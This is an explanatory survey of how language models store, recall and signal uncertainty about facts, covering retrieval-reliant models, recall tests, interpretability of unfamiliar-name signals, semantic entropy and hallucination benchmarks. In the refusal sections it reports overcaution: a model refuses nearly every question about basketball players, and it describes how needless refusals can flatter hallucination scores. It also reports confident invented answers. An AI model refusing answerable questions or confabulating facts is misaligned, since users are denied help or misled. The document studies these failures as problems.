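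As intended, the models could recall almost nothing. In the pair trained on the most text, accuracy without a source was 33.8% for the standard model and 3.7% for the knowledgeless one, on a test that Petroni and colleagues had introduced for BERT. But the knowledgeless models made better use of sources. With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, one trained on 10 billion tokens scored 44.9 on a set of real search questions, compared with 35.7 for its standard twin, and it abstained on 19% of them instead of 11%. When the models could choose whether to search, the knowledgeless one searched on 56% of the questions and its twin on 41%. The retrieved text failed to support 13.2% of the knowledgeless model's answers, compared with 21.5% of its twin's, and the knowledgeless model's confidence was better calibrated.

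It is less clear that forgetting caused these gains. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on text without names. Its average score on questions with a source rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three-quarters of the gain from training without names throughout. Its accuracy without a source fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for the model that never saw the names. The comparison is imperfect because the continued model had extra training, but it suggests that a model can learn to rely on its sources without losing most of what it has memorized.

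The researchers concede that a model without stored facts is of little use when the search fails or no source is available. They also don't know whether the gains would persist in models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Why a model may need facts of its own

Critics of a strict separation argue that a model needs knowledge in its weights to use an external store well, because it has to know enough about a subject to ask a sensible question. Crespin and colleagues give the example of "9-hydroxyrisperidone". A model that doesn't recognize this as a chemical compound might try to look up its population. They conclude that retrieval and stored knowledge are "entangled rather than substitutable", even though they built a system to keep them apart.

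In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the short description of each subject that KARLA normally adds to the prompt. Accuracy on questions about little-known subjects fell by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. The model therefore needs information about what kind of thing each subject is, but that information doesn't have to be in the weights, because the description came from the database. More general knowledge, such as the fact that drugs have side effects and cities have populations, seems hard to move out of the weights. It rarely goes out of date, and Zhao and colleagues want to keep it there anyway.

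Judging a source is harder without specific facts. If a retrieved page says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that has learned it is in Paris has a reason to doubt the page. A model without such facts could compare several sources, but if they all copied the same mistake, it would have no knowledge of its own to check them against. Training a model to defer to its sources, as Kim and colleagues did, also makes it more likely to accept a false claim from them.

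A database of subjects, relations and values covers only part of what a good answer contains. In KARLA's encyclopedia-style test passages, 22% of the tokens came directly from YAGO, and the model had to produce the rest. The model can use only the relations it has learned, so adding a new one requires more training. When KARLA wrote biographies, a reference source supported at most 59% of its claims, compared with less than 27% for the unaided models. But KARLA did no better overall than the simpler method of putting the subject's records in the prompt, which it beat at only one of the four model sizes.

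These objections are strongest against a model with no specific facts in its weights, and weaker against one that has memorized many facts but checks an external store before it states anything. Someone who accepts that compromise still has to decide which to trust when the weights and the store disagree.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Each experiment so far covers part of the question. Cohen and colleagues compared matched models, but only small ones. Crespin and colleagues changed the records, but compared a model they had trained to use them with one they had only prompted. A better test would compare three large models with the same design and training text. One would learn facts in the usual way, another would learn them and then be trained to follow sources, and a third would learn as few as possible. All three would use the same store and search software.

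The researchers would then correct some records in the store, delete others and falsify others. They would attach the date and origin of each change so that a model had some basis for telling a correction from a forgery. Some questions would name the subject exactly, while others would only describe it, so that the model would need some knowledge to find the right record. The scoring would penalize wrong answers more than abstentions.

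If the third model followed the corrections, rejected the forgeries and found the right records as often as the others, developers would have little reason to keep specific facts in the weights. If it accepted many more forgeries or often failed to find the record, those facts would be worth keeping. If the second model did as well as the third on corrected and deleted records, developers could get the main benefits of an outside store without removing specific facts from the weights.

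## Whether a wrong answer means the fact was never learned

A language model can get a fact wrong because its weights don't contain it, or because they contain it but the question doesn't bring it out. The statistical argument about rare facts in the training data concerns the first case. Accuracy scores don't separate the two cases, which have different remedies. Developers can fill gaps with more data or a larger model. To make stored facts easier to retrieve, they would have to change later training or let the model do more computation before it answers.

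Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. They conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test, and that most of the remaining errors are failures of recall. The evidence is good for facts of that kind, but it is much less relevant to the obscure facts that the statistical argument concerns.

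### Separating storage from recall

One of the researchers' examples is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question follows the order of the source text, with the club as the answer. A reverse question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and to write ten questions about each:

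- Two questions test encoding, meaning whether the model can reproduce the fact in a context like its source. They include the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence.
- Four questions test recall and leave out the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, with one of each close to the source's wording and the other in everyday language.
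- The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking (text that a model generates for itself before its final answer) and eight times without. That produced more than 4 million answers, which another model marked. The grade for a question *q* is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals do not count. A model passes if its grade is above 0.5, so with eight clear answers it needs at least five right. The two definitions are then

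$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, but knows it only if it passes all four recall questions. One success is enough for encoding because the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that usually completes it correctly has presumably drawn on its weights. Knowing requires all four because someone who knows where Oasis first played can answer however the question is worded, and whether it gives the band and asks for the place or the reverse. The researchers didn't let models think when measuring encoding, so that they couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

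Together, the results place each fact in one of five profiles. The table applies these profiles to the Oasis fact and gives the share of all facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and one smaller open model.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage, and fails the recall questions even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
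| Recall failure | Completes the passage with "the Boardwalk", but fails a recall question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but passes all four recall questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and passes all four without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage, but works out the club with thinking, perhaps from what it knows about music in Manchester | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

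Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts in the test and GPT-5 encoded 95%. When answering without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Size seems to help mainly with storage. From the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to the largest, with 27 billion, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

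Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and each result was independent of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts, because encoding takes one pass in two chances, but know only about 66%, because knowing takes four passes out of four. Real results aren't independent, so the effect must be smaller. Still, leaving out the reverse questions makes the comparison fairer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the missing passage can explain failures on at most about 17% of encoded facts, compared with 35% under the full definition. Even 17% is well above the 5% of facts that GPT-5 had not encoded.

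Recall also depends on how well known a fact is. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. An error about a little-known subject is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model never learned the fact, at least if Wikipedia covers the subject.

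### The reversal curse

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, about nine points lower than for direct questions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had shown this weakness under more controlled conditions in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. When the questions followed the training order, the model gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 50% of the time. When the questions reversed that order, accuracy was about zero in both cases. When a model trained with the name first saw the description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

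Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The usual explanation, set out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that training a left-to-right model on the sentence "A is B" teaches it to predict B after A, but not A after B.

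Calderon and colleagues instead interpret the reversal curse as a problem of recall. They argue that a model with no link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis should do badly on reverse questions in any format. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the fact is in the weights, but it doesn't show that the weights link it in both directions. Because "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from each band in turn and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk. A model that had learned the fact only in the forward direction could choose correctly this way, and would fail only when it had to produce the name itself. The result is therefore compatible with the older explanation, but it counts against treating a wrong answer to a reverse question as a sign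 that the model never learned the fact.

The reversal curse may depend on the training data as much as on the type of model. When Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of fine-tuning data for a model with 1 billion weights, its success rate on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50% (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

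Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. This is what we would expect if thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored.

The models trained to think also gave right answers more consistently across the eight attempts. If thinking only made answers more varied, a right one could turn up more often by luck, but that can't explain the greater consistency. Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues had only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so the benefit may depend on training a model to think.

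In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps by altering the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA was 26.2%, up from 20.6% without thinking. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which suggests that the model can use the extra computation even when the text is meaningless. Results got worse with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

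The content of the thinking text also matters, since it often lists possible answers or related facts. The researchers extracted the facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did much better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got the name right when given a list of the earlier kings. Listing possible answers may also be how thinking helps with reverse questions. Once a model has written "Oasis", it can use the link it learned in the forward direction.

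But the model may also invent the related facts. When all the facts in the thinking text were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

Training a model to reason about facts has so far helped less with obscure ones. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correctly answering quiz questions from TriviaQA. Its performance improved by 9.9% on TriviaQA but only 0.6% on SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts. Either the weights lacked many of the SimpleQA answers, or the improved reasoning did not carry over to harder questions.

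### Whether the source passage gives the answer away

The claim that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded nearly all the facts depends on their being unable to guess the answers from the passages. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro screen out guessable facts. Its instructions ruled out "South Africa", for instance, as the completion of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. About 36% of the candidate answers passed the checks.

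Still, a model's rating of an answer as hard to guess doesn't measure how often models guess it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded just 14% of the facts, so most passages don't make the answer obvious. But a stronger model could infer more from the same clues, so its score may overstate what it has stored.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hints from stored knowledge. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Some of these corrections could be guesses, since anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might say Paris.

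To control for this, the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer. They gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer, and compared cases in which the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely. If the token were only a hint, the model should continue with equal confidence from either. The four models in this experiment were more confident after the correct token for 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. So some of the corrections draw on stored knowledge, but the margin is modest, and a Wikipedia passage contains far more clues than one token.

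### Facts that appear only once

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority as training data, so even its least visited pages are poor examples of the facts that the statistical argument concerns, which are those the training data never state. The argument uses singletons only to estimate how many such facts there are. Thinking can't help a model recall a birthday that was never in the data, so both accounts could be right, but about different facts.

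In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing singletons. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models, for names and terms that occur exactly once. On four-option questions about these, the model with 7 billion weights was right 54% of the time and the one with 32 billion was right 68% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, but a model can often rule out some options. On questions about events after their release, the two models scored about 33% and 44%. If they guess equally well about singletons, they recognized the answers to roughly 30% and 44% of the singleton questions. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers had dropped any question about later events that one of the models could answer without seeing the options.

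So the weights do store some information about things that appear once in the training data. But the search matched exact names, so it could miss mentions under another name, and it counted names instead of facts. Multiple-choice questions also test only recognition. Ye and colleagues argue, based on the models' internal signals, that the models had encoded these facts but failed to retrieve them. However, those signals predict whether an answer is right, and they could indicate that an answer is doubtful even if the model never stored the correct one.

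Even if a model stores a singleton, it will probably struggle to recall it, because a singleton comes in only one wording. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the pretraining data stated it in several wordings. Repeating one wording was not enough. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that models had more trouble using a fact after training on one repeated statement than after training on varied examples.

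A test of singletons would also have to allow for lucky guesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model usually give correct answers that it rarely gave before, and treats those rare answers as knowledge that was hard to reach. This interpretation is plausible when there are very many possible answers. But a model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 24% chance of guessing the right date at least once in 100 attempts.

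In the clearest test, researchers would plant invented birthdays in a large model's training data, some once and others many times in varied wording. They would train a second model on the same data without the birthdays. They would then ask both models to complete the text leading up to each birthday, and to answer ordinary questions about it with and without thinking first. The second model's success rate would measure how often the answers can be guessed.

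If models store facts that appear only once in training but often fail to recall them, the first model should complete the original text far more often than the second, fail many of the ordinary questions, and recover many of those answers by thinking. If one appearance is too few to store a birthday, the first model should do no better than the second on any of these tasks. Under either account, both models should fail on a third set of birthdays that was in neither model's training data.

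## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A model asked for a birthday that was never in its training data can avoid a false answer only if something distinguishes that question from ones it can answer. Researchers have looked for this difference in the network's internal vectors, in confidence scores computed from the model's outputs, and in whether the model answers or declines. These can give different results, since a model may guess even when its vectors or outputs contain a usable sign that it lacks the answer, and may decline for reasons unrelated to what its weights contain.

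### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, for an internal sign that the model has facts about a given name. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail to recall one it has stored.

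To find the signal, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's vectors *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction, *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is its strength in this vector, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few directions are active at once, and a person can often recognize what those few have in common.

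For every direction, the researchers measured how often it was active at the last token of unknown names and subtracted how often it was active at the last token of known ones. A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They calculated this score separately for each of the four types of name and picked the direction with the highest minimum score, which ruled out any that worked only for one type, such as basketball players. They found a direction for known names in the same way.

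The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, a direction for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and a direction for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In a further test on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the directions for unknown names were active more often and the directions for known names less often.

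A signal that researchers can read isn't necessarily one that affects the model's answers. To find out whether this one does, they added a multiple of a direction to the vectors while the model was running, a technique called steering:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

The researchers had found the directions in the base model but steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. On samples of 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-weight model refuse almost every time, whatever the type of name. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could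 write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The last of these results is the most informative about how the model normally works. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to. Adding such a large vector shows how much the direction can affect the model, which may be more than it usually does. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

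The signal seems to affect recall as well as refusal. In Geva and colleagues' account, attention in the upper layers carries the requested attribute from the name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that do this attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention even for known names.

When asked directly "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the same model favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. So a model can have a fairly clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows the name.

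### How a familiar name produces a false answer

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable parts, called features, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on a given prompt.

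Researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features in a language model is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress this default, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Michael Batkin is an invented name, so nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

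This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. Their explanation is that:

1. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it suppresses the "can't answer" features.
2. The model has no strong association between Karpathy and the title of a paper he wrote.
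3. The probability still has to go somewhere, and a famous title from his field gets the most.

The switch can fail because it responds to the name, while the answer depends on both the name and the relation. A model might have read about Karpathy's jobs and lectures hundreds of times without storing the title of any of his papers. The same failure could occur when the weights contain a fact but the question doesn't elicit it.

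If this is right, models should invent the most about moderately famous people. They would decline questions about strangers and answer correctly about celebrities. A local politician's name would be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but not familiar enough for the model to get the details right. Neither study tested this directly. Lindsey and colleagues analysed individual prompts, and they report that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of those they tried. Still, two teams using different tools on different models found much the same mechanism, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

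There is also some evidence that a model has an internal signal of whether its answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered without declining, and looked for a direction whose activity just before the reply differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was also active on news text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which means that for a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the signal is stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore has some information about its own errors, but a developer who relied on this signal would miss many of them and flag many correct answers.

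### Confidence computed from the outputs

Most users and many researchers can't see a model's internal vectors, so they have to estimate its confidence from its outputs. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of getting Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights to predict their own success.

In the simpler test, the model answers a question and is then given the question and its answer again, with the options "true" and "false". The probability it assigns to "true" is its estimate of being right. The largest models were reasonably well calibrated on this task, and they did better when they were first given several other answers they had produced to the same question.

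The other way was to train a model to estimate, before it answered, how likely it was to get the question right. This estimate rose when the researchers added a document with the needed information to the prompt, as it should if it depends on what the model can use. But the estimates were less well calibrated on types of question that were not part of this training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 became less well calibrated in later training. On part of a multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 points after the later stages.

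Those figures are old, but newer work on open models also suggests that a model often contains more information about whether an answer is correct than its outputs show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models produce up to 1,000 answers to each question, then compared two ways of ranking the right answers above the wrong ones. A classifier that read the model's internal vectors outperformed scores based on output probabilities by 40% on average. In some cases the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

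More is lost between estimating confidence and acting on it, as with the open models that declined most of Moon's questions despite having usable information about their answers. Confidence does have some effect on behaviour, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes experiments in which strengthening or weakening an internal confidence signal changed how often models abstained accordingly.

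### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

Another way to estimate confidence is to compute semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model can judge. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of the answers in group *g*, the semantic entropy is

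$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Suppose a model answers each of three questions ten times, and no two answers to a question have exactly the same wording.

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Alan Turing born? | London 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Where was Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born? | Florence 5, Rome 3, Naples 2 | 2.30 | 1.03 |
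| Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Olaf Scholz 10 | 2.30 | 0 |

Entropy is the same for all three questions if each wording counts as a separate answer, but semantic entropy correctly marks the answer about Conti as doubtful. A developer could have the model abstain whenever its semantic entropy is above some threshold. The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA is in effect a two-sample version of this method.

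Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for a version of Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false question. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, it still ranked the right one as more doubtful about a fifth of the time.

No amount of sampling will close that gap, as the third row of the table shows. A model trained before Friedrich Merz took office may give the same outdated name for Germany's chancellor ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy is then zero, as it is for Turing's birthplace. The same happens with a widespread misconception, or with a false association strong enough to produce the same wrong answer every time, as the link between Karpathy and the ImageNet paper might. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their method to what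 they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms on questions with two true answers, such as Yann LeCun's citizenship. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes how to avoid most of it with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal vectors during a single answer. Since the probe imitates semantic entropy, it should miss the same consistent errors.

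### Whether models decline when they should

Developers can use a computed confidence in the software around a model, but most people see only the model's answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests those answers on questions that a careful respondent would decline, drawn from 20 collections. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a word problem from which the researchers removed a number.

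Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining. Training a model to reason before answering made it abstain less, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. This is probably because the practice problems nearly always have a solution, so a model is rarely rewarded for pointing out that a number is missing. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, but the researchers do not believe it taught them to reason about uncertainty.

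This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking helps models recall facts. Both can be true, since the same training could make a model better at finding answers and less likely to abstain when it can't find one. But *AbstentionBench* mostly measures whether a model detects a defect in the question. A question about an obscure painter's birthday has no such defect, and the model has to detect instead that its own weights lack the answer.

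### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a knowledge test that Artificial Analysis includes in its Intelligence Index. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy for current models. Each question has one short answer. For example, on a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

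The models get no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

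The hallucination rate differs from the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, replaced the 600 that it had published, and corrected others, so scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original version. It now publishes a new sample of questions, which developers could train on. When v1.1 appeared, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, which showed no sign of such training.

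### Current results

The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort (the effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

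Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It failed to give a correct answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

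The table compares these figures with those of three models from November 2025, when the test still had its original questions. The percentages of wrong answers, the negative net scores and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (original version) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
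| GPT-5, high effort (original version) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (original version) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, and only two others scored above zero. A year later, Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gives far fewer wrong answers because it answers so many more questions correctly. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the gain, since most models score lower on v1.1 of the test than on the original.

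Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon ranks higher depends on the penalty for an error. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy, which is at most a third of Fable 5.2's 12%. (GPT-6.2 Astra is less accurate than Fable 5.2 and guesses about as readily, so it must be wrong on more than 12%.) With a penalty of one point per error, Fable 5.2 comes first. With a penalty of nine points, the strictest that Kalai and colleagues used, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Argon would lose at most 36 points, and it would finish above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might guess less if the prompt stated the penalty.

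A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows very little. The third-lowest rate on v1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights. On the original version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. Suppose a small model attempts 10 questions out of 100 and gets 4 right and 6 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 6/96, or about 6%, although most of the answers it gives are false. A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. That score would have put it fourth among the 36 models in 2025, but it would be 67 points behind the leader now.

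These figures come from hard questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, so all of these models should make far fewer errors on ordinary questions. A model's overall rank also does not hold in every field. In the 2025 results, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three different companies.

### What the spread implies about training

Hallucination rates among the most capable models range from 4% to 59%, even though all the models receive the same questions and the same instruction to answer only when confident. These rates would be similar if they depended mainly on how many facts the models store, so the spread suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal.

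Google's releases support this. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest rates on the original version, 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. Gemini 4 Argon is at 4% on the new version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first for knowledge at the time, so Google doesn't seem to have achieved the drop by making the model refuse everything. The scores don't show what Google changed, but such a large drop between successive versions makes it hard to believe that a capable model must guess whenever it lacks a fact.

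This evidence fits the view that models guess because developers reward guessing. It is also consistent with the statistical argument, which sets a minimum error rate only for a calibrated model that has to match its training text. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody outside these companies knows whether they penalized wrong answers during training, added examples of abstention, or did something else.

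The effect of thinking is less consistent than *AbstentionBench* suggests. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, has a rate of 4% at medium effort, even though it thinks at length. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 11% for it at high effort in October 2026. More thinking may produce more candidate answers and so make a model more likely to state one. But the published scores for Fable 5.2 at its three highest effort settings imply rates of 57%, 59% and 57%, which is no real difference.

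### The cost of needless refusals

Models can refuse many questions that they would have answered correctly. Gemma 2B refused almost every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues had to leave those players out of their search for a signal of wrong answers. A model that refuses a whole category like this isn't basing its refusals on what it knows about each player.

A model that refuses a question it could have answered correctly gets lower accuracy and a lower net score on AA-Omniscience. The results don't show how often this happens, because refusals of questions the model couldn't have answered look the same. A needless refusal also slightly lowers the hallucination rate, because it enlarges the denominator.

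For example, suppose two models would each get 60 questions out of 100 right if they had to answer them all. The first declines 38 of the 40 questions it would get wrong and only 3 of the 60 it would get right. It gives 57 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 2/43, or about 5%. The second declines 95% of questions at random. It gives 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a rate of 2/97, or about 2%. The second model looks better by hallucination rate alone, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

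The harm done by a needless refusal depends on whether the model can search for the answer. If it can't, the user gets nothing. If it can, a refusal can trigger a search, and a needless search wastes only a little time and money. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems that pass questions on to other tools. Even then, the model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing.

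### Testing for real self-knowledge

The simplest check is to make a model answer the questions it declined and see whether it gets most of them wrong. GPT-5-mini did get most of them wrong on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis could add such a run to AA-Omniscience, which would show how many right answers Gemini 4 Argon withholds to keep its rate at 4%.

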